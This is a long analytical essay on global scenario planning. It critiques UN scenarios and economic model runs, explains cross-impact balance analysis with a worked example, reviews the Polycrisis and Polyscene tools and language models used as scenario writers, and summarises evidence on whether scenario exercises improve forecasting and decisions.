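In several places the numbers don't match the narratives. In the climate cataclysm narrative, only a fifth of the 2025 population survives and numbers are still shrinking, yet GDP recovers by 2075 in the corresponding run. Just to match 2025 output, each survivor would have to produce five times as much as people did then. Runaway AI is a disaster in the narrative but a boom in the run, which assumes massive growth from 2050. In the war run, famine cuts GDP by 80 per cent of its 2025 level in 2070, and GDP barely regains that level by 2075. If output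 fell to a fifth of its 2025 level, it would have to grow by about 38 per cent a year to recover by then, but Undheim and Ahmad also describe growth as negative throughout those years.

Economic decline is a poor proxy for extinction. The world economy of 1900 was a small fraction of today's, yet it supported about 1.6 billion people. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that they did not model deaths and recommend that future studies do. They also suggest using 10 to 1,000 times as many indicators, but that would not help much as long as modellers choose the rebound themselves.

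A second catastrophe does more harm if it arrives before the world has recovered from the first, a modest point that doesn't depend on a model. The speed of recovery therefore matters to planners at least as much as the number of hazards, and cooperation could plausibly affect that speed, for example through emergency lending or shared grain reserves. The one combined run with a governance crisis cannot test whether cooperation has this effect, because the crisis arrives together with a climate disaster and an economic collapse.

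### Models that assume continuity

Critics of quantified scenarios describe a return to the old trend after a shock as continuity. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper by seven specialists in global scenarios, defines a discontinuity as a significant shift in the structure of society and its environment, rather than a passing disturbance. By this definition, a single catastrophe in Undheim and Ahmad's scenarios is not a discontinuity if the economy simply recovers, even when billions of people die in the narrative.

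The paper attributes what it calls "continuity bias" to four causes. Many analysts believe that change is gradual and that shocks average out. Scientists are reluctant to speculate. Governments take part in major assessments and must agree on the result, which favours cautious futures. And modellers prefer what their equations can handle. They estimate those equations from past data and apply them decades ahead, changing only the inputs. An equation that relates trade to income, for example, reflects a period in which contracts, shipping insurance and international payments mostly worked. If cooperation collapsed as completely as it does in Breakdown, that relationship might no longer hold.

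Critics quoted in the paper complained in 2014 that the storylines of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways "all run on like clockwork" to the end of the century. Even the regional rivalry pathway describes slow progress, with average income roughly doubling by 2100. None of the pathways includes a large war or a breakdown of the world economy.

*Global Discontinuity* recommends involving a wider range of people in writing scenarios, putting more effort into the narratives, adopting a code of professional ethics and developing new kinds of model. Its most specific idea is to model a rupture as two fairly stable states separated by a chaotic period, allowing different equations before and after. It also recommends agent-based models, which simulate many individuals or organisations acting by their own rules, so that a bank run or a wave of border closures can emerge from their behaviour. A simpler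 remedy is to add "wild cards" to existing scenarios, as researchers have done with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, using a pandemic and a collapse of the internet. The UN's unpublished triggers could have been used in the same way.

These remedies need assumptions too. Somebody must write the equations for the world after the rupture, and there are no data to estimate them from. Modelers can choose the rules that agents follow in a simulated panic almost as freely as Undheim and Ahmad could choose their growth rates. The paper also overreaches when it calls continuity arguably the least plausible future. The world economy resumed growing soon after the financial crisis of 2008 and the first year of COVID-19, so it is reasonable to measure disruptions against a base case that assumes growth will resume. The paper's criticism is strongest for catastrophes, since they are the events most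 likely to make the equations stop holding.

Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) proposes a middle way between large models and purely qualitative methods. It argues that large models "demand unrealistically precise estimates" of many quantities, while purely qualitative methods cannot combine causes of different strengths. Under its approach, experts judge roughly how strongly one system affects another, and quantitative methods then combine those judgements. The results are less exact than a large model's, but they don't imply more precision than the underlying knowledge supports.

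### Why numbers persuade more than they should

A loss of "$34.5 trillion" is given to three significant figures, but the assumption behind it, about how far tension between China and the United States would reduce trade and investment, may be little better than an informed guess. Readers seldom see that assumption, so the figure can seem more certain than it is. A storyline is less likely to mislead them this way because people know that stories are invented.

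Numbers also make a model's omissions easy to miss, because readers of a total rarely ask which kinds of harm it leaves out. If a run of Status Quo has no variable for trust in the news, the damage from disinformation is counted as zero, or as whatever effect on governance the modeller thought reasonable.

The support between storyline and model can also be circular. A writer imagines that failed cooperation makes the world poorer, a modeller lowers productivity growth to match, and the model produces a poorer world. If the writer then cites that result as evidence for the storyline, the assumption is being used to support itself. The UN's mention of modelling is especially open to this problem because readers are told that the scenarios draw on a model but cannot see its inputs.

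Numbers are still worth publishing despite these problems. Readers can find the contradictions in Undheim and Ahmad's war run because it was published with growth rates and dates, but they can't check Breakthrough's temperature claim in the same way. Modellers can show how uncertain their figures are by running each scenario with a low, a middle and a high value for the most important assumptions, and publishing the range. In the productivity example, Breakdown would then result in a loss of 5 to 22 per cent of output by 2050, depending on when countries stop sharing knowledge and how much that slows growth.

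## Checking scenarios for consistency and coverage

A convincing storyline can contain parts that could not happen together, and a set of good storylines can still omit an important future. The United Nations relied on a group of experts to find these faults. Other analysts have used calculations to check for both.

### Expert review

The United Nations presented its draft scenarios to a group of experts "for feedback and validation" before finalising them. It does not say who the experts were, what they objected to or what the writers changed as a result. The review came after the modelling, when replacing a lead hazard or adding a fifth scenario would have meant repeating most of the work.

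Reviewers are good at finding errors in their own field. A glaciologist could have noticed the missing step between the ice-shelf collapse and the floods in Breakdown. Careful readers also notice when two nearby passages conflict. In Status Quo, many governments cut their networks off from one another, yet new disinformation campaigns follow. A reviewer might ask whether the campaigns come from abroad and, if so, how they get through.

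Conflicts between distant parts of a storyline are harder to find than conflicts between neighbouring parts, because a storyline that makes 15 claims contains 105 pairs, and nobody compares them all while reading. Groups have other weaknesses. Ross and Ross (2026) note in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that a majority or a few dominant people can settle a panel's consensus, and that organisers rarely record dissent.

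Missing futures are the hardest fault for reviewers to catch, because reviewers respond to the text they are given. If they share the writers' background, they will probably overlook the same possibilities. "Validation" is also too strong a word for this process, since nobody can yet compare a scenario for 2050 with actual events. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments on its draft reports along with the authors' replies. If the UN had done the same, readers could judge how strongly its experts had challenged the scenarios.

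### Cross-impact balance analysis

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a method in 2001 that forces analysts to consider every pair of factors. It works as follows:

1. List the factors that shape the future and the possible states of each.
2. Score how far each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
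3. Choose one state for each factor. This combination is a candidate scenario.
4. For each factor, add up the scores that its possible states receive from the chosen states of the other factors.
5. Keep the combination only if every chosen state has the highest sum for its factor, or ties for it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for all the other combinations.

In symbols, let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and let z_i be the state chosen for factor i. The combination is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor:

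Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, recommends that the scores for a state's influence on the alternative states of another factor sum to zero, because promoting one alternative inhibits the others. He illustrates the method with five acquaintances who may each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. The method can reveal such indirect links even though experts score only direct influences.

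Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) report in *Socio-technical energy scenarios* that practical studies typically have 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, which gives thousands to billions of combinations. Group discussion, the usual way to write storylines, cannot cover so many.

### A worked example

This example uses three factors with two states each. Cooperation is weak or strong, and people distrust or trust public information. AI development is raced, with rivals hurrying to be first, or paced, with developers going slowly enough to test for safety. The scores below are invented. Each score is for the state named at the top of its column, and the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed.

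| Influence of | on strong cooperation | on trusted information | on paced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cooperation | | −2 | −2 |
| Strong cooperation | | +2 | +2 |
| Distrusted information | −2 | | −1 |
| Trusted information | +2 | | +1 |
| Raced AI | −1 | −1 | |
| Paced AI | +1 | +1 | |

Suppose a scenario combines strong cooperation, trusted information and raced AI. Strong cooperation contributes +2 to paced AI and trusted information contributes +1, so paced AI has a sum of +3 and raced AI has −3. Raced AI has the lower sum, so the combination is inconsistent. The next table shows the sums for all eight combinations. A positive sum favours the state named at the top of the column, and a negative sum favours its opposite.

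| Combination | Strong cooperation | Trusted information | Paced AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, distrusted, raced | −3 | −3 | −3 | Survives |
| Weak, distrusted, paced | −1 | −1 | −3 | AI does not fit |
| Weak, trusted, raced | +1 | −3 | −1 | Cooperation and information do not fit |
| Weak, trusted, paced | +3 | −1 | −1 | Nothing fits |
| Strong, distrusted, raced | −3 | +1 | +1 | Nothing fits |
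| Strong, distrusted, paced | −1 | +3 | +1 | Cooperation and information do not fit |
| Strong, trusted, raced | +1 | +1 | +3 | AI does not fit |
| Strong, trusted, paced | +3 | +3 | +3 | Survives |

One survivor resembles Breakdown and the other Breakthrough.

The result depends on the scores. An expert might object that cooperating governments pool their data, chips and researchers, which speeds AI up. If that expert changes the effect of strong cooperation on paced AI from +2 to −1, raced and paced AI tie whenever cooperation is strong and information trusted. Three combinations then survive, including one with strong cooperation, trusted information and raced AI. At −2, raced AI outscores paced AI under those conditions, and the Breakthrough combination disappears. A change from +2 to 0 makes no difference, because trusted information is enough to keep AI paced. Analysts can run this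 test on every score to find out which disagreements between experts change the result.

The method can also show where a failed combination leads. The analyst moves each ill-fitting factor to its highest-scoring state and repeats until nothing changes. With the original scores, the strong, trusted, raced world turns into Breakthrough in one step. The weak, trusted, paced world never settles, because all three factors flip at once and then flip back. But if cooperation adjusts first, this world becomes Breakthrough, and if information adjusts first, it ends in Breakdown. As Weimer-Jehle notes, the order of adjustment never changes which combinations survive, but it can change how many others lead to each.

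### Whether middle futures are unstable

All six rejected combinations mix favourable and unfavourable states. If real influences resemble these scores, the world can remain at either end of the cooperation axis, but the positions in between, where the UN placed Status Quo and Progress, are temporary. A planner would then focus less on how to operate under Progress than on what could move the world from Progress towards Breakdown.

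This lesson calls for caution because it depends on each favourable state promoting the others, which is the UN's own unproven assumption that success in one area spreads. The example also has no moderate states, so it cannot show that moderate cooperation is unstable. If each factor had a third, moderate state that influenced nothing, then with all three factors at moderate, every sum would be zero, every state would tie and the combination would survive. Universal indifference survives in Weimer-Jehle's example for the same reason.

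An unstable future can also last a long time. The method does not estimate how long a combination will last, so one that fails the test might collapse within months or persist for 20 years, and a government planning for 2035 needs to prepare for it either way. Many catastrophes are temporary. A worldwide cyber failure that engineers repair within hours will never appear as a stable state, so analysts who keep only consistent combinations may discard the events they most need to study.

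### The older climate storylines

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published four main families of storylines in 2000 and presented them as equally plausible. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored the storylines with cross-impact balance analysis. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

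Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from her doctoral work. Some storylines described trends that reinforce themselves, while others described transitions. Futures with emissions possibly higher than any in the published set were perfectly consistent and remained highly robust when she changed the scores. The futures with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy, so the case for them depended heavily on how much one thought international policy could achieve. She recommended making policy an explicit factor so that readers could see this dependence.

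Schweizer pointed out that emissions at the time were following the highest rates the panel had considered, which seemed to support her result, but emissions growth has slowed since the early 2010s. Consistency means that a future could sustain itself, but doesn't guarantee that it will happen.

Still, this is the best published case for the method. The panel's writers were experienced and their storylines had gone through review, yet a systematic search found a group of futures they had neglected. Schweizer attributes such gaps to overconfidence, particularly to imagining futures too similar to the present.

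### A model of the polycrisis

The Cascade Institute has applied the method to the whole world to study the "polycrisis", meaning several linked crises that worsen one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) divides the world into 11 systems, such as health, energy, inequality and world order, each with three to five possible states in 2040. This gives 4.05 million combinations. The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how the states affect one another, and 11 combinations passed the consistency check.

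Nine of the consistent combinations are so similar that the team treats them as one future, Illiberal Decline, marked by poverty, authoritarian rule and violence. Another, Mad Max, is a general collapse. The last, Hope, combines strong democracy with innovation and falling environmental damage. When the team let the inconsistent combinations adjust step by step, over three million ended in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in Hope.

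These results complicate the idea that middle futures are unstable. In the largest versions of Illiberal Decline, the world has split into blocs or fragmented, growth is low and civil or proxy wars are widespread, but food production, transport and some form of elected government continue. These futures are much closer to Status Quo than to Breakdown, and they attract more combinations than any others. But they reinforce themselves less strongly than collapse does, scoring about 60 on the model's measure of self-reinforcement, compared with 116 for Mad Max.

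Homer-Dixon and colleagues go too far when they call the survivors the world's "most probable futures". The number of combinations that lead to a future does not measure its probability, because the count gives equal weight to every starting point, including those unlike today's world. The count can also change with the order of adjustment, as the worked example showed. Four of the five largest survivors pass the test only because the rule allows ties. These four form two pairs, and the futures in each pair differ only in the amount of warming, so the scores do not determine whether the world warms by more or less than 4°C.

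In Weimer-Jehle's method, a larger score means a stronger influence, but Homer-Dixon and colleagues use it to mean greater confidence that the influence exists. A weak influence that everyone accepts could therefore outweigh a strong one that experts dispute, and for catastrophic risks the disputed influences are often the important ones. Ross and Ross avoid this problem by recording strength and confidence separately.

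The team calls the existence of Hope "a finding of great significance". It shows that the team's own judgements are compatible with a stable good future, which is useful but is little evidence of whether the world could get there. The model's main advantage is openness. The team plans to publish the scores and its reasons for them online, so that anyone can change a score and rerun the analysis.

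### Coverage

Coverage is how fully a set of scenarios includes the futures that matter. Cross-impact balance analysis checks every combination of the listed factors, but it misses futures that depend on unlisted ones. It also produces end states without the events that lead to them, so a writer still has to supply that history.

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, generates the histories as well. An analyst first lists the possible events, what each requires and what each changes. The analyst also specifies what each country or company wants and which uncertainties distinguish one outcome from another. The program then searches every chain of events up to a fixed length and returns one scenario for each outcome it can reach.

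Several rules keep the chains believable. An actor must have a reason for what it does, such as gaining something it wants or responding to a move against it. Later actions must connect to earlier ones, and a chance event such as an accident counts only if somebody acts because of it. The scenario must also end differently from what the organisation expects and affect something it cares about. The program does not rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

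In their main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modeled six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) as they stood on 1 January 2021. They set the starting relations from a week of machine-coded news and from tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. Countries could take 65 types of action, and each of the 15 pairs could end up at war or at peace, so there were 32,768 conceivable outcomes. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight of these outcomes.

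| Wars at the end of the scenario | Which of them broke out by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Both |
| Russia–United States | None |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Iran–United States |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |

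Of the fifteen pairs, five go to war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those five actually fought during the next five years, and none of the other ten did. Each of the three real wars is the only war in one of the scenarios.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also tested four shipping routes from the same date, asking whether the route would close, whether ships would divert and whether a manufacturer that depended on it would halt production. Each run produced the same three outcomes: a closure alone, a diversion alone, and both together, all with the factory still running. For the Suez Canal, these included the blockage by the *Ever Given* in March 2021, but the researchers do not count it as a success because they had used it to set their thresholds. They count as successes the diversion of ships from the Red Sea after December 2023, the closure and diversion at Baltimore in 2024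 and a partial diversion at Panama. None of the three outcomes occurred at the Strait of Hormuz during the test period.

The Suez run missed factory stoppages, the consequence a manufacturer would have cared about most. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped work at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the program, a factory halts only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is too long a chain for the five-event limit. Raising the limit to seven still produced only three outcomes. The limit therefore makes the program more likely to miss slow, cumulative disasters, especially a global catastrophe that develops through a long cascade.

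### How much the retrospective tests prove

The starting data already rated seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, and all three future wars came from those seven. A random choice of five from the seven would have included all three wars 29 per cent of the time. That is a fairer comparison for the program than a random choice of five from all 15 pairs in 2021, which would have included them about 2 per cent of the time. The program improved on a simple list of the seven bad relationships by dropping two pairs, Russia–Israel and China–United States, that stayed at peace.

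The definition of success is also generous. Abdelwahed and colleagues count two countries as at war if each strikes the other's forces or territory, so the brief exchange between Iran and the United States in June 2025 qualifies. But each scenario describes which of the 15 pairs are at war at the same time, and by that stricter standard only one of the eight ever matched the world, the one in which only Russia and Ukraine are at war. All three wars were under way at once from 22 to 24 June 2025, a combination that appears in none of the eight scenarios or the three added by a limit of seven events.

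The scenarios' chains of events are less accurate than their outcomes. In the Russia–Ukraine scenario, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, but Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in 2025 the United States did. Ships in the Suez scenario divert because of a blockage, but the actual cause was attacks. In the Panama scenario, ships go around South America, but the actual diversion was by rail. The program returns one chain for each outcome and does not select for realism. A government that prepared for these chains would have watched for some of the wrong warning signs.

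Hindsight may also have played a part. Abdelwahed and colleagues rightly took the precaution of setting their conflict thresholds using news from 2020. But they chose the countries, actions and rules after the wars had happened, and it would be difficult for anyone to make those choices without being influenced by the wars. They fairly present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

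A stronger test would be to fix the rules now, publish scenarios for the next five years and compare them with what happens. The news database goes back to 1979, so researchers could also run the same rules from many earlier dates and for countries that did not go to war. They should report how many outcomes the program lists each time, because a program that listed every possible war would be useless even though it never missed one.

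### Language models as scenario writers

Most organisations would find it easier to ask a language model for scenarios than to write 65 types of action. Ross and Ross had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate a panel of experts on Germany's energy transition. The five simulated experts debated each item, then agreed on 15 factors with three states each and scored how the factors affect one another. The cross-impact analysis ran 10,000 times with random changes to the scores. Ten more simulated participants, representing groups such as industry and labour unions, then chose a preferred pathway, and three modelling experts turned it into numbers.

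This takes days instead of months, and an organisation with little money can repeat it whenever conditions change. It also leaves a transcript of more than 250,000 words, far more than the UN published about its expert review. But the five experts are all the same model with the same training data, so prompting them to disagree cannot make their errors independent, and independent errors are the main reason to consult several people. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. They also told the characters choosing a pathway to prefer ones that reach net zero, so that choice is not evidence that such a future is likely.

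They also warn that in any cross-impact study, a combination can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story, because the factors may rest on conflicting assumptions or the sequence of events may be hard to justify. They use random shocks to test the effect of small errors in the scores, but acknowledge that the method does not model a rupture that changes how the system works.

Fluent writing makes weak scenarios difficult to spot. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell machine-written scenarios from human ones. GPT-4 used the narrowest vocabulary of the three models, and none of the models wrote futures for 2030, 2040 and 2050 that could be told apart. These models are several generations old, and current ones may do better. The comparison across decades is still worth repeating on any new model, because a scenario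 that would suit any decade does not describe how the future comes about.

Using another model as the judge only partly solves the problem. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace AI risks, had 45 workers rate 450 machine-written scenarios. For the rest it used a judge from a different company's family of models, because models tend to rate their own output more highly. Two models' plausibility ratings, grouped into positive, neutral and negative, agreed 98.9 per cent of the time. This may mean only that both models rate nearly everything as plausible. A better check would be to include some scenarios with deliberate contradictions and count how many the judge rejects.

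The choice of judge can also affect the result. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) reports difficulty finding one model and prompt that did well at rating severity, magnitude and plausibility together. The study instead combined several judges, with roles such as a media manager and a foresight analyst, and could take the score for each quality from different judges.

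Language models are probably most useful where people run out of time or imagination. A model could suggest missing factors, propose scores with reasons, or draft the list of possible events that Polyscene needs. Experts would then correct these inputs, and an algorithm would search the combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that a language model cannot guarantee that a story follows a set of rules, whereas their program rejects any chain of events that breaks one. The rules still have to be right, which is hardest to ensure for scenarios in which global cooperation collapses.

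## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Scenarios can be fully consistent without improving their users' judgement. Planners claim that scenario exercises widen the range of futures people consider, reduce overconfidence, improve decisions and prompt earlier action. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a minister could take a cyber failure more seriously after an exercise and still fund the wrong defence. Evidence is scarce for all four. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most writers on the method assert that it works but rarely support this with a robust or standardised test. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement and found three,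 all on students.

### Range and confidence

A manager might say she is 90 per cent sure that her company's market share will fall between 12 and 18 per cent. Overconfident people make such ranges too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges on strategic questions of their own choosing, and the ranges grew wider after the students had used scenarios. This suggests that scenarios widen people's view of the future and make them less sure of it. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question twice.

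Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group, in 1996, and got the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate, with forecasts spanning five decades. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who used none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because of the control group or because the MBA students were more familiar with their questions.

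They then tested experts from freight companies, government agencies and universities, who judged 16 possible investments for a state transport department and 15 for an ocean port, looking 30 years ahead. The experts gave their views before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and a third time after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios. Between the first and third rounds, 55 per cent of the judgements changed in the state study and 69 per cent at the port. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because some experts became surer and others less sure. In the state study, the share of recommendations in favour of an investment fell from 80 to 73 per cent.

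Working through a single scenario made people more likely to favour investments that suited it. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes across all investments. Whoever writes a scenario can therefore influence the judgements people make after using it. The UN's storylines may steer readers towards joint action in this way.

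The experts who were most certain at the start changed about 36 per cent of their judgements after working with one scenario, while less certain experts in the state study changed almost 70 per cent. If overconfidence is the problem, the exercise had the least effect on those most likely to be overconfident.

### Decisions and accuracy

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested scenario planning in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, and people may rate a decision highly because they enjoyed the process or worked hard at it.

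In their third study, at a federal transport agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ran from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure, the most flexible. After the experts saw several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for the third of the four options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This study also had no control group. The experts could see on the questionnaire how flexible each option was, and the organisers asked them which investments were useful in most scenarios, so some may have given the answer the organisers seemed to want. Flexibility can also delay protection, because a city that holds money in reserve may still need ten years to build a sea wall.

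A forecasting tournament provides a better test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training, and to work alone or with different amounts of contact with others. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Over the first year, the volunteers forecast 85 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

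Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the result and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. The table shows the published scores averaged across the three ways of working, for questions open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
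|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved accuracy overall, but nearly all the gain came in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. Probability training helped throughout. This makes sense if imagining alternatives helps most before the news begins to rule them out. The result is mildly encouraging for planners, who work far ahead of events, though the typical question in the tournament closed after about three months. However, the scenario course also warned people against overpredicting change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, warnings that participants in an ordinary scenario workshop may not get.

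### Earlier action

The best-known evidence that scenarios prompt earlier action is a single case, Shell's readiness for the 1973 oil embargo. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger companies may be more likely to use it in the first place. Their own experiments cannot settle the question, because they took their last measurements on the day of the workshop.

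Governments can ignore even good scenarios and forecasts. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on how scenarios influence policy and concluded that well-crafted scenarios may have no effect if they lack support from the relevant people or are poorly embedded in the organisations that should use them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from a tournament run for the US Director of National Intelligence and from a similar effort. Whether a scenario leads to earlier action probably depends more on who commissions it and whether that person controls a budget than on how well it is written.

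### Why a good story seems likely

Suppose the UN's Progress scenario depends on five steps: governments share vaccines, the sharing contains the pandemic, the success inspires climate initiatives, countries begin to govern new technologies together, and verified information counters disinformation in many regions. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. For the whole scenario to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of about 87 per cent.

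Readers rarely do this multiplication. Each step seems likely and explains the next, so the whole story seems likely too. People then judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives the example of someone who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

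Schoemaker argues that planners can put this fallacy to use. If a manager wrongly dismisses a future, a vivid story will make it seem more likely, and one bias will counteract the other. But planners cannot control how much a story changes a reader's estimate. Raising one reader's estimate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent may be a useful correction, but the same story could raise another's to 40 per cent.

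Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found that scenario exercises can greatly inflate experts' probability estimates. He asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to a summary of his 2005 book on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had imagined Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario and Alberta seeking closer ties with the United States. Imagining each outcome raised the probability they gave it without lowering the probabilities they gave the others.

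Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent, so an outcome rated at 79 per cent would drop to 50. This would not correct the experts' judgement, because they had also raised their probabilities for events that never happened. The largest errors came from specialists in the topic whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the odder scenarios and did better.

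The failure looks somewhat worse than it was because Canada stayed together. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. If they had approved it, experts who took a break-up seriously would have looked wise. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will always score badly when little changes. But probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens, and a government that budgets on such numbers will overspend on some dangers at the expense of others.

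The results for Tetlock's foxes and the transport experts suggest that scenario exercises move people who are already open to other futures, sometimes too far, and have less effect on people who are certain. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar resistance in judgements about the past. Professional observers of world politics who had strong theoretical commitments and liked firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

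### Turning storylines into questions

Scenario planners often refuse to attach probabilities to their futures, while forecasters think a future without a probability gives a decision-maker too little to act on. Scoblic and Tetlock propose that each should supply what the other lacks. Planners write several distant futures, then break each one into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show which future is emerging. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and revise them as news arrives. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking for clarification. "Will cooperation improve?" fails. These three questions come closer to passing, and they concern peacekeeping, aid and climate commitments, on which states can act together or withdraw:

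- Will the UN have more uniformed peacekeepers deployed on 31 December 2028 than on 31 December 2026?
- Will OECD figures show that donor governments gave more health aid in 2028 than in 2025, after inflation?
- Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will the government of any G20 country notify the UN that it is leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change?

A question is useful only if its answer is more likely in some futures than in others. The example below uses the last question and three possible futures, in which cooperation in 2035 is lower than today, similar or higher. Unlike the UN's four storylines, these three categories cover every possibility. The numbers are invented.

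| Cooperation in 2035 | Starting probability | Chance of a withdrawal by 2028 | Probability after a withdrawal | Probability if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40% | 50% | 69% | 28% |
| Similar | 40% | 20% | 28% | 45% |
| Higher | 20% | 5% | 3% | 27% |

Each figure in the fourth column is the product of the second and third columns in that row, divided by the sum of the three products, 29 per cent. That sum is also the initial forecast of a withdrawal. If forecasters later raise it to 50 per cent because of an election result, the probability of lower cooperation rises to 49 per cent before any country has left. Scoblic and Tetlock regard this early warning as the method's main advantage over the intelligence services' traditional lists of warning signs, which record only events that have already happened.

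The third column is a matter of judgement, and a planner who believes in the cooperation axis may exaggerate how much a withdrawal reveals. The questions may also overlap. One election could lead a country to leave the Paris Agreement and cut its health aid in the same month, and an analyst who treated these as independent signs would count the same evidence twice. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a diverse cluster of questions partly for this reason.

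*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman), by researchers at RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, turns the idea into a five-step procedure. A team breaks its scenarios into drivers and observable signals, turns the signals into questions and keeps those whose answers would be most useful. When an answer contradicts a key assumption, the team revises the scenario. No trial has tested the method, so nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions than scenarios or forecasts alone. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which did the work, has since closed.

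### The case against probabilities

Critics argue that under deep uncertainty, a probability looks like knowledge but contains almost none. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), the RAND analysts Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes consider the question "What will the future bring?" unanswerable and prefer to ask what people can do now to shape the long term. Analysts can compare policies across many futures without deciding which is likely. Probabilities can also narrow a reader's view, which scenarios are meant to broaden. A minister who learns that Breakdown has a 5 per cent chance and Status Quo 60 per cent may read only the Status Quo scenario.

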